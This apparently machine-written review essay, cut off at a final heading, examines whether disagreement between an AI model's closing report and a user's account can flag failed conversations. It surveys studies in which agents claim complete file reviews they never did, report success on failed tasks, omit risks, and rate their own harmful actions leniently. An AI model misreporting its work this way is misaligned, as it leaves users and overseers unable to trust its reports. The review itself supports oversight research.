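# Disagreement between a model's account of a conversation and the user's account as an oversight signal

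## What are the two accounts, and how can they disagree?

After a person asks an AI model a quick question or leaves it to work unattended for an hour, there can be two accounts of what happened. The model usually ends with a message about what it did, and the user may thank it, complain, or leave a rating. Disagreement between the two accounts is one candidate for an oversight signal, which is any observation that helps the people responsible for an AI system find the conversations that went wrong.

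Comparing the two accounts is attractive because people don't have time to read every conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in December 2024 that the scale and diversity of what language models do make comprehensive safety monitoring very difficult, and that users' privacy is also an obstacle. According to OpenAI figures reported by the trade publication IT Brief UK, an automated monitor covered tens of millions of the company's internal coding runs over five months in 2026, while human reviewers received about 1,000 conversations, many of which staff had provoked as tests. Outsiders see even less. In a pilot on conversations from April and May 2026, Anthropic gave its partners grouped outputs that its own staff had reviewed first.

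Reading a transcript does not always settle the matter either. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, a 2026 study of public chat logs, found that thoroughly reviewing one transcript can take extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance. Reviewers also often have no correct outcome to check against, because a customer's request doesn't come with one the way the fixed test tasks in a benchmark do. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) acknowledges that many real-world tasks have no definitive label for whether the model complied.

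Reviewers choose which transcripts to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests, for example, selecting transcripts by their error messages, or selecting successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. Disagreement between the model's account and the user's would be another reason to open a transcript, provided it points to real failures often enough to be worth the time.

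### The accounts and the record

The model's account is whatever the model says happened. It can be a closing report, a rating of its own work, an admission of faults, or an explanation of why it acted as it did. Closing reports matter most for agents, which are models that act through software by issuing tool calls, such as searches, file edits and database changes. OpenAI describes a more formal kind of account, called a confession. After giving its main answer, the model receives a further instruction to list every requirement the answer should have met and judge whether it met them. In training, this second output is rewarded only for honesty. Explanations can be confabulations, which sound plausible and sincere but do not reflect what caused the behaviour.

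The user's account is whatever the user says happened, such as a rating, a complaint, a correction, or a description of the result. Much of it appears unprompted in the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses a scheme with one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying it was wrong and explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing information. An outright objection or correction is pushback. Rephrasing is a much weaker sign, since the user has not said that anything failed. A failure that draws no overt reaction from the user is an invisible failure.

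Both accounts can be checked against the record, which consists of the transcript, the tool calls, the files and the state of the system afterwards. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), the record should be treated differently from the agent's account because the agent writes its own plan and final report, while the surrounding software logs each tool call as it happens. *HINTBench* (2026) lists some plain conflicts between report and record, such as an agent telling the user that an email went out after the email tool returned a failure, or reporting that all five files uploaded when only three did. These are false successes, claims of completion that the final state of the system contradicts. Overclaiming is the wider term for reporting any work or level of completion that the model's own record contradicts.

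The record has gaps too. It contains what the user typed, which may not fully express what they wanted, and it usually leaves out what happens after the conversation ends.

### What each side is placed to know

Users mostly see the finished work. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time. They noticed indirect cues, such as an abnormally long run, and otherwise relied on reviewing the output.

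*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what the person requesting the work can see from what the agent can see. The requester has their own messages, the files they supplied and the agent's earlier replies. The agent also has its tool calls and their outputs, its notes, and any memory loaded from previous sessions. Jiang and colleagues ran eight current models through scripted research and business projects and had another model read each reply from the requester's position. Of 480 replies, 54% failed because the requester could not have interpreted them, they did not answer the request, or they were in the wrong language. Most of the failed replies referred to material the requester had never seen or used labels the agent had coined while working. After three or more rounds of tool use, the failure rate was 70%. A user who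 describes the agent's work from such a reply is partly guessing, so some disagreements will arise because the reply was unreadable, even though the work was good.

The model's advantage is access to the intermediate steps. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that a confessing model can also draw on the internal reasoning behind its answer, including reasoning it never put into words. They had not yet tested whether this makes confessions about a model's own answers more accurate than confessions about another model's transcript. They also warn that a model might answer people's questions honestly without disclosing things nobody thought to ask about. A model can also lose this access. In the projects that Jiang and colleagues ran, when the history grew too long, the software replaced it with a summary the agent had written, and the agent then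 reported partly from that summary.

The user has access to their own intention, which the model lacks. The argument for giving users special standing here comes from research on labelling text. Researchers usually pay outsiders to label what a writer meant or felt, and *iSarcasm* (2019) objected that such labels rest on no evidence of the writer's intention. *Authors Should Annotate* (Ma, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection. Users of a commercial chatbot answered 1,962 multiple-choice questions about their own feelings during a conversation, and outsiders then read the conversations and tried to pick the same answers. Crowdworkers matched the user 33% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four options. Language models matched the user about 43% of the time, as did hand-picked experts on a sample of 300 questions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*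 (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that both human and machine labellers had significant trouble recovering writers' own emotion labels.

The gap is probably smaller than the numbers suggest. One question in the study by Ma and colleagues concerned the smell of coffee hair dye, and its options included "Frustrated", "A bit annoyed" and "Wanting to avoid it", which one person could reasonably feel at once. Three of the six authors also work for the company whose chatbot supplied the data. More important for oversight, the questions were about feelings. Users know best whether they wanted a morning flight, but they are not authorities on what the airline's database contains.

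*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) provides evidence closer to task work. Models revised answers that users had criticised in 1,000 cases from real conversations, once with the criticism and once without it. Seeing the criticism raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. However, a judging model decided which issues were resolved, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on these conversations. Agreement was good in a companion experiment with planted errors, where feedback raised the larger model's rate from 86% to 96%. But that feedback came from the model that had planted the errors, so the result shows that telling a model about an error helps, but not how often real users can do so.

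A user's intention can also change during a conversation. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that consult their users, includes tasks that cannot be completed as first specified, and the user's reply may change the instruction entirely. A verdict given at the end may then refer to a goal that did not exist at the start.

Users also have the advantage of using the result afterward. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a session in which an agent tested a plugin's start-up against a stand-in for the real client program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The user's next attempt hung, which nothing in the agent's context could have shown.

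The timing of a user's account clearly matters, because the account can shift once the user knows the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) measured this shift. Participants shopped with a chatbot whose training had rewarded immediate approval, and rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the average fell to 2.65. For a second chatbot, trained on feedback informed by simulated outcomes, the average barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. The study had 200 participants, one shopping task and a small model that is now old, so the size of the drop will not carry over to other settings.

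### Verdicts and contents

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an airline's assistant to change her booking. The assistant reports that it has moved her to "Friday's flight", and she thanks it for booking the morning flight. The airline's database shows her on the Friday evening flight.

The two sides have a content disagreement: they describe what was asked, done or delivered in incompatible ways. The assistant's phrase refers to the evening seat it has just booked, and hers refers to a morning seat that she does not have. This is not a verdict disagreement, in which one side calls the conversation a success and the other a failure, because both report success. Each account looks fine on its own. Her thanks would count as a sign of a satisfied customer, and the assistant's report would pass a check against the database, because the flight does leave on Friday. Even side by side, the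 two messages are easy to misread, since a morning flight on Friday is also "Friday's flight". A reader has to check the booking to see that the messages cannot both describe it.

Whose mistake it was depends on what she typed. If her request included the word "morning", the assistant booked the wrong flight. If she meant a morning flight but didn't say so, the assistant carried out an ambiguous request without asking.

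In the opposite pattern, the assistant and the user agree about what happened but disagree about whether it was a success. Suppose the assistant writes that it has moved her to the Friday evening flight, and she answers that this is useless because she has a meeting at noon.

Researchers can score cases like this when they build the whole environment themselves. *τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes its airline tasks as booking, changing and cancelling flights. The simulated customer cannot see the agent's tool calls, and the agent cannot see the customer's instructions. At the end, a program compares the database with the single correct outcome and checks that the agent told the customer everything necessary. A real airline has the database but no file stating the correct outcome to compare it with.

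Verdicts alone give four combinations, and each can arise from sound work or from failed work.

| Model's verdict | User's verdict | If the work was sound | If the work failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | The task is done and both sides know it. | Both are mistaken, as with the evening seat. |
| Success | Failure | The user misread the result, could not follow the report, or had come to want something else. | The user has caught a false success. |
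| Failure | Success | The model reports a fault that is trivial or not there. | The model admits a fault that the user cannot see or has not yet run into. |
| Failure | Failure | The task was impossible and the model rightly stopped, or the model gave in to a mistaken complaint. | Both have recognised the failure. |

Giving in to a mistaken complaint is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. The satisfaction–success gap is the share of conversations rated satisfying that failed the task. It includes failed conversations from both rows in which the user's verdict is success, whatever the model reported.

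No row in the table above establishes what actually happened. *MMG2Skill* (2026) tells a model judging an agent's run without a grader to treat "done" as only a claim and "cannot finish" as a hypothesis, because some tasks really are infeasible. OpenAI uses a similar grid for confessions, but it compares the model's account with whether the answer actually complied, so someone has to know the truth before filling it in. The table above needs only the model's account and the user's, and the user may also be wrong. It has no place for users who say nothing.

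### Judges, base rates and false alarms

Overseers who cannot read everything often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades a conversation or an output. Two numbers describe how well a judge works. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound conversations it flags. Both measures also apply when the flag is a user's complaint or a model's admission of fault. How likely a flag is to be right also depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations that failed.

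Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the problem using a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If that judge reviews 1,000 conversations of which 50 failed, it flags 35 of the failures and 95 of the 950 sound conversations. An overseer who only counts flags will believe that 13% of conversations failed, when 5% did, and nearly three in four of the flagged conversations will be sound. If 500 had failed, the same judge would flag 400, so the count would understate the failures. At 250 failures it flags exactly 250, but only because the 75 failures it misses happen to equal the 75 false alarms.

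When both rates are known, the overall count can be repaired:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the first case that is (0.13 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10), or 5%. Lee and colleagues estimate the two rates from a smaller sample that people have also graded. The correction estimates how many conversations failed but doesn't help identify which ones.

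A judge may also share the blind spots of the model it grades. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real conversations in which the revision informed by the user's criticism resolved the issue and the uninformed revision did not. When they asked a strong judge to compare the two, it preferred the informed revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the small one. The check on whether an issue was resolved was weak here too, but the result is a reason to want an account that doesn't come from a language model.

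How much a second account adds depends on where its errors come from. Two accounts are conditionally independent if, once an overseer knows whether the conversation failed, learning one account's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. The airline customer's account may well not meet this condition. If she read "Friday's flight" and assumed it meant the morning flight, her thanks are based partly on the assistant's report.

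## How accurately do models report what they did?

A reviewer can check a report against the record by working out what trace each claimed action or outcome should have left. Reading all 240 files should have left tool calls in the log, and a completed refund should have left a change in the database. A report can be right about the outcome and wrong about the actions, or the reverse. An agent that reports running a test suite it never ran has overclaimed even if every test would have passed, and an agent that describes its steps correctly can still be wrong about whether they achieved the goal. Omissions are harder to check because they give the reviewer no claim to start from, so the reviewer must already know what the report should have contained.

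Apart from work on reports that real users challenged, most studies comparing a model's report with what it did don't include a user's account. When these experiments include a user, another model plays that role.

### Reviews that skipped files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents large collections of files to review and logged what the agents read. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios: auditing a billing service's security, checking an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting mathematical proofs, and turning a software team's backlog into a work plan. The collections ranged from 100 to more than 500 files. Each fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested, so those agents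 had room to read everything. The researchers broke no tools, hid no inputs, and asked each agent in the prompt to report how it had scoped its review. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own coding software, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Claude Code. Each model was run 20 times per scenario, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

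The rule for having "touched" a file is deliberately lenient. Software lists the lines in each file that appear nowhere else in the collection, and the file counts as touched if any one of those lines appears in the output of a tool call by the main agent or a subagent (a helper that the main agent dispatches). A search that returns one such line is enough, though a bare filename isn't. The rule therefore misses a good deal of overclaiming. An agent that saw one line of each proof and claimed to have read them all would count as truthful, and in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agents had read less than half of the lines.

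When a run had left files untouched, an LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.8) classified its report as an admission, an omission or an explicit overclaim. An admission disclosed that coverage was incomplete. An omission didn't mention the gap but didn't claim full coverage either. An explicit overclaim stated that the agent had read files in full when at least one of them was untouched, with no qualification to excuse the gap. The judge saw the agent's final message, its saved report and the list of touched and untouched files, but not the transcript. Software had already determined what the agent read, so the judge only had to interpret the wording.

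Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a report that misled by omission or explicit overclaim.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 32.4% |
| Files untouched, gap admitted | 152 | 76.8% |
| Files untouched, gap not mentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
| Files untouched, complete review claimed | 409 | 58.2% |

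The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed full coverage. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in another 66%. Someone who checked only for false statements would have rated Grok 4.6 by far the most honest of the twelve models.

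An incomplete review could still include most of the files. In a follow-up experiment, six Claude and GPT models working without subagents touched 87% of the files on average. In the main experiment, agents that had seen under a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had seen almost everything.

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each scenario to test whether a false claim of completeness could hide something that mattered. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. This was mostly because agents had not fully read the relevant evidence. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others. The false claims gave users no reason to look for missed defects, though they did not cause the misses. The 1.8 ratio is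 rough because it pools scenarios of very different difficulty. This pooling also helps explain why runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects, since admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were generally harder to find.

The follow-up experiment also tested requiring agents to use subagents, which cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the reviews that stayed incomplete, the misleading share rose from 81% to 94%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. But across all 600 runs, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% because fewer reviews were incomplete, and that fall would matter more to someone who has to rely on the reports.

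The headline percentages should not be applied to other work. The researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus. The behaviour also occurs outside their test. They note that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic.

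Even a stricter count of lines read would miss some false claims. When asked to sign off on a single faulty proof, some agents restated the defective step in its correct form, certified the proof, and said they had checked it line by line. It would be recorded in the log that they had the file in front of them, so the error could be found only by comparing the restated step with the original.

### Claims that the task is done

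False success is easier to establish when a program can inspect the final state. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used 9,876 published conversations from tau2-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Of these, 1,730 had failed the benchmark's own check of the final state, and Advani sorted them by the phrasing of their closing messages. The 616 false successes used expressions like "has been processed", the 753 honest failures used expressions like "I cannot" or offered to transfer the customer, and the 361 ambiguous cases had both kinds of phrase or neither. Human labels matched the phrase-based ones in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

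36% of failures ended with a false claim of success. But someone reading closing messages needs to know what share of success claims are false. That share was 7% if all 8,146 successful conversations also ended with a claim of success, and higher if some did not.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can independently check the state of the system. Agents may claim less when the other party can check, which would matter a great deal for the value of users' accounts. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, since there was one such domain and it contained just 15 false successes. The share also varied widely by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to write in its reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether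 it had.

Sorting messages by phrase could mistake confident language for failure, so Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed attempts that had such an entry. The models were GPT-4o and others from its period, all long superseded. The figure excludes two of the four agent designs because they always recorded success when they finished, regardless of the outcome.

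An overseer without access to the final state might ask an LLM judge to read the transcript. Advani tried five judges with several prompts on tau2-bench and scored each by how often it rated a random false success as more suspect than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the task was done. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

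The paper's more striking comparison is less reliable, because it overstates how much worse the judges did than the classifier. The paper reports that when each method flags 10% of conversations, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But its precision figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test conversations and only about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its conversations could therefore find no more than 22% of the false successes.

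Agents that act in a physical or simulated space may also be unable to tell what they have done. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed 20 models in simulated houses and gave them tasks such as finding or moving an object. The agents saw only first-person images and received no signal that an action had worked. They were supposed to end with a report, which a program checked against the simulator. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each brought the house into the required state in about 40% of episodes. Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, but InternVL3.5-38B did so in only 17.4%, largely because it kept acting after the task was done until it ran out of steps.

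GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often made the opposite mistake of reporting a status that did not match the simulator's, including success on tasks they had not completed. Even when they only had to report the state of a visible object, such as whether it was on or off, GPT-5.4 gave a correct final report in 72.0% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45.6%. When Chen and colleagues told agents whether each action had worked, most agents completed more tasks, but only some reported more accurately.

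When a model has only images to go on, a false report may be an honest mistake about the world. That doesn't explain the false reports in OverclaimBench, where the agents' own tool calls showed which files they had opened.

### What an accurate report leaves out

A report can leave its reader badly informed even if every sentence in it is true. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information users miss when they see only an agent's messages. Coding agents worked on 37 real software issues in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and reporting, and assessing the remaining risk. For each stage, the researchers wrote questions about facts in the agent's full log, such as what had failed or which risk remained open. One model answered the questions twice, once from the full log and once from only the messages the user would have received.

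Over 4,799 questions, the reader with the full log scored 92.7% and the reader with the reports scored 52.0%. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could have supplied the information. On the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the gap between the two readers was still 34.8 points at the last stage, just after the agent had been told to assess the remaining risk.

In one case, an agent repairing the web framework Django worked out that, with certain custom user models, changing a password could cause a server error on the account holder's other device instead of logging it out normally. The agent's progress reports never conveyed this, so a user who read them would have had no reason to ask about it.

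A report should be shorter than a log, since most of what an agent does interests no one. Xu and colleagues tried to account for this by having two models mark which questions a supervisor would need answered. On the questions both marked as relevant, the gap was 36.1 points, not much smaller than before. No human supervisors judged relevance, so it is uncertain how many of these facts would have changed anyone's decision.

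Reports more often mentioned the missing facts with too little detail than left them out entirely. Two human annotators examined a sample of these facts and estimated that 55% and 59% of the gap came from facts mentioned with too little detail to answer the question, and 42% and 34% from facts never mentioned. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact didn't help readers. Adding the supporting evidence raised scores by 19 points over a bare mention, although the evidence was chosen using the correct answers. When a model that had seen the full log rewrote the reports at the same total length, scores rose by about eight points, so length was not the whole explanation. A checker that only looks for a mention of a problem will pass many reports that don't explain it.

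### Claims of success and admissions of failure

These errors could reflect general carelessness, in which case agents would deny real successes about as often as they claimed false ones. Most of the designs above cannot test that. Smyth and colleagues classified only reports on incomplete reviews, and Advani classified only failures, so neither could have found an underclaim, in which an agent reports failure after doing the job properly.

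In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other AI agents. They then checked the final reports from 61 runs against the coding agents' actions, the files they delivered and the test feedback they had received. They did not count a failure on the final acceptance tests against a report about earlier testing. The record contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

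GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations resolving, one round after feedback had scored both practice cases at 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash understated one task's scores in a report that asserted completion. It wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its log showed one of them scoring 36 and 22.

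If the nine contradictions had been spread at random among the 61 reports, the chance of all nine being in reports that claimed completion would have been less than 2%. That is reasonable evidence that the contradictions were concentrated in those claims, but the test favored reports that admitted partial completion. The agents that builders created from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the acceptance tests, so nearly all of them fell short and an admission of partial completion was unlikely to be wrong.

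A fairer test needs many real successes, so that agents have enough chances to wrongly report failure. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test. Nine combinations of model and software controlled a simulated two-armed robot on 25 tasks, three times each. An agent could end an attempt by declaring success or failure, and a hidden program checked the physical outcome without showing the agent the result. Adding up the paper's counts for all 675 attempts gives the following totals.

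| Agent's verdict | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 173 | 74 |
| Failure | 2 | 72 |
| None given | 9 | 345 |

Here the errors were mostly false claims of success. When agents gave a verdict, they wrongly claimed success on about half of failed attempts and wrongly reported failure on 1% of successful ones. As a result, 30% of the success verdicts were false, compared with 3% of the failure verdicts.

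Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may encourage agents to overstate what they did. If the people or models grading an agent during training see mainly its final message, a report that discloses a gap may score lower than one that claims the work is complete. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it would not cover every case, since a robot agent may misjudge what its cameras show. Training models to admit faults is an attempt to reverse this incentive.

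Readers of a report should therefore initially trust an admission of failure much more than a claim of success. But models admitted only 15% of the failures in CodeActionBench, 20% of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, 24% of the AppWorld failures and 44% of those on tau2-bench. An overseer who opened only the conversations with admissions would have missed most of the failures in all four. A missing verdict was also a sign of failure in CodeActionBench, where 345 of the 354 attempts that ended without one had failed. Usually the agent had run out of time or tool calls, which the surrounding software records anyway.

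How much to doubt a model's claim of success depends on how hard the task was and what the claim covers. The share of claims that were false was at least 7% on tau2-bench, 9 in 40 in AgentSWE and 30% in CodeActionBench. In OverclaimBench it was at least 53%, even assuming that every run that touched all its files also claimed a complete review. A claim's wording is little help in judging whether it is true, since false claims are often as confident as true ones.

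Admissions of failure may also lose some of their advantage in reliability over claims of success as models improve. GPT-6 Astra performed best in CodeActionBench, with 55 successes in 75 attempts. It still leaned towards claiming success. It wrongly did so on 3 of the 17 failures it gave a verdict on, and it denied only 1 of its 55 successes. But because it rarely failed, only about 5% of its success verdicts were false (3 of 57), compared with about 7% of its failure verdicts (1 of 15). These counts are tiny, but for any model, as failures become rarer, claims of success become more reliable and admissions of failure somewhat less so.

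None of these admissions came after a real user complained. A model that gives in to a mistaken complaint would make a false admission, and these experiments could not record false admissions of that kind.

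## Can models judge their own work and admit its faults?

Besides reading a model's closing report, an overseer can ask the model to review its work, score it or list what went wrong. If models answered well, their answers would reveal many of the failures that closing reports leave out. Researchers have mostly checked these answers against test suites, experts or LLM judges, and seldom against a user's account.

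### Early hopes and early failures

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tested whether model-written critiques help people check model-written answers. Labellers who saw the critiques found more flaws of every severity than labellers who didn't, with the biggest gain in minor flaws. They also took slightly longer and gave the answers lower ratings. They edited 15.3% of the critiques they used, and a person still decided whether each critique was right.

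Models did worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to change an answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options on that test often look relevant, and a request to reconsider may push the model towards one of them.

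Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this method, GPT-4's score on the same maths test rose to 97.5%. Other gains came from a poor first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first request on one constrained writing task, the score was 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

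Researchers concluded that the models they tested could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) likewise found that models had difficulty finding errors but could fix a mistake once someone told them where it was. A user who points to a fault may therefore supply the information the model lacks.

Researchers have since trained models to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach models to correct themselves over several turns, and S²R, which trains models to verify their work as well as correct it. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did, because the errors that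 stronger models still made were deeper.

Models sometimes leave errors uncorrected even when they can recognise them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled errors in their own output and errors from an outside source. It found an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, made up of errors that models had the knowledge to catch but missed in their own output. Making a model continue with a word such as "But" or "However" restored some of the missing corrections, so something about the model's position in the conversation had kept it from using its ability to correct them.

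### Rating work in the conversation that produced it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how much that position matters. They asked ten models to rate work for correctness or risk in three formats. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the user asked the model to do the work and rate it in a single reply. Self-attribution bias is the extent to which a model rates the same work more favourably in the second or third format than in the baseline.

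In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software issues, and a test suite determined which patches worked. GPT-5 then scored a random working patch above a random broken one 99% of the time in the baseline, 92% when the patch appeared in its previous turn, and 89% when the patch and the rating were in the same turn. The rate fell mainly because GPT-5's scores rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

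When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the figure stayed at 99% even in the two formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. Those formats lowered the figure only when the rater had written the code itself. A developer who tests a self-monitor on stored examples from other models would therefore overestimate how well it works. However, some computer-use tests showed the bias even with actions the rater had not generated.

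The shifts could be large. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve a patch written by following a malicious instruction planted in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Extreme shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason for longer produced no consistent improvement.

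Merely telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation had little effect, usually moving its average score by no more than half a point out of ten. Khullar and colleagues think that producing the work acts as a commitment that biases the later judgment. That would explain why the bias is generally strongest within a single turn, where the model rates the work directly after presenting it as a solution. They have not tested this explanation, however, and approval of insecure patches rose most in the previous-turn format instead.

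A baseline of 99% is also remarkably high for judging code by reading it, so the broken patches may have been easy to recognise. The experiments did not cover long sessions in which an agent takes many steps. Still, the remedy is simple enough to adopt now, since an overseer who wants a rating only has to copy the work into a new conversation and ask there.

### Comparing self-ratings across models

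Before trusting a model's review, an overseer might want to know whether the model applies the same standard when it reviews as when it works. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, call this generator–evaluator self-consistency. They ask a model to produce something with a given property and then ask the same model whether the result has it. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to solve its own version. The test needs no answer key. Because some agreement happens by luck, they adjust the score:

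consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Scores varied widely across ten models and 491 concepts. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then denied that the line had all of them.

A more consistent model may not be a safer reviewer of its own work. In a medical test, the more consistent models more often repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Among models with equal scores on a medical exam benchmark, the fitted odds of repeating a mistake are about three times as high for a perfectly consistent model as for one whose consistency is at chance level.

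That result depends on differences among just ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept. Dropping one of the twelve consistency tests, the one on answers supported by incomplete reasoning, also weakened the relationship substantially. A tendency to say yes may explain part of the relationship, since a model that approves whatever it sees can often agree with itself while catching no mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

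The number of faults a model admits can mislead in a similar way. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) studied over-inference, which means asserting things about a user that the user's own statements do not support. Twelve models received three facts about an invented person and wrote texts including a dating profile, a gift suggestion and a description of the person's home. Each model then sorted every claim it had made about the person as grounded, reasonable, stereotyped or fabricated, with the last two counting as over-inference. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the twelve, sorted the claims by the same scheme. On a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time about which ones were over-inferred.

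| Model | Over-inference by its own audit | Over-inference by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, so models that admitted less over-inference tended to commit more of it. The 95% interval, from −0.90 to +0.06, includes zero, so there may be no relationship. Much of the result also depends on two weak models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, the published rates give a correlation of only about −0.33.

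Sun and colleagues suggest that the models label their claims with different degrees of strictness, and that lenient ones label nearly everything reasonable. If so, a model's audits would still be useful for comparing its own replies. For pairs of replies with one above and one below the model's median level of over-inference, the model's own audit identified the worse reply 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, and more than 75% of the time for nine of the twelve models. An overseer should therefore compare a model's admissions with that model's usual rate. A low rate of admissions is a poor reason to prefer one model over another.

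Models' descriptions of their general habits are even less informative than their judgments of a particular piece of work. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of their own verbosity correlated at 0.40 with ratings by others. For responsiveness, boldness and deference, the correlations were between −0.10 and 0.18, all with wide margins of error. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a generic report predicted a model's measured behaviour better (average rank correlation 0.18) than the model's self-report did (0.06).

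### How much of this is favouritism?

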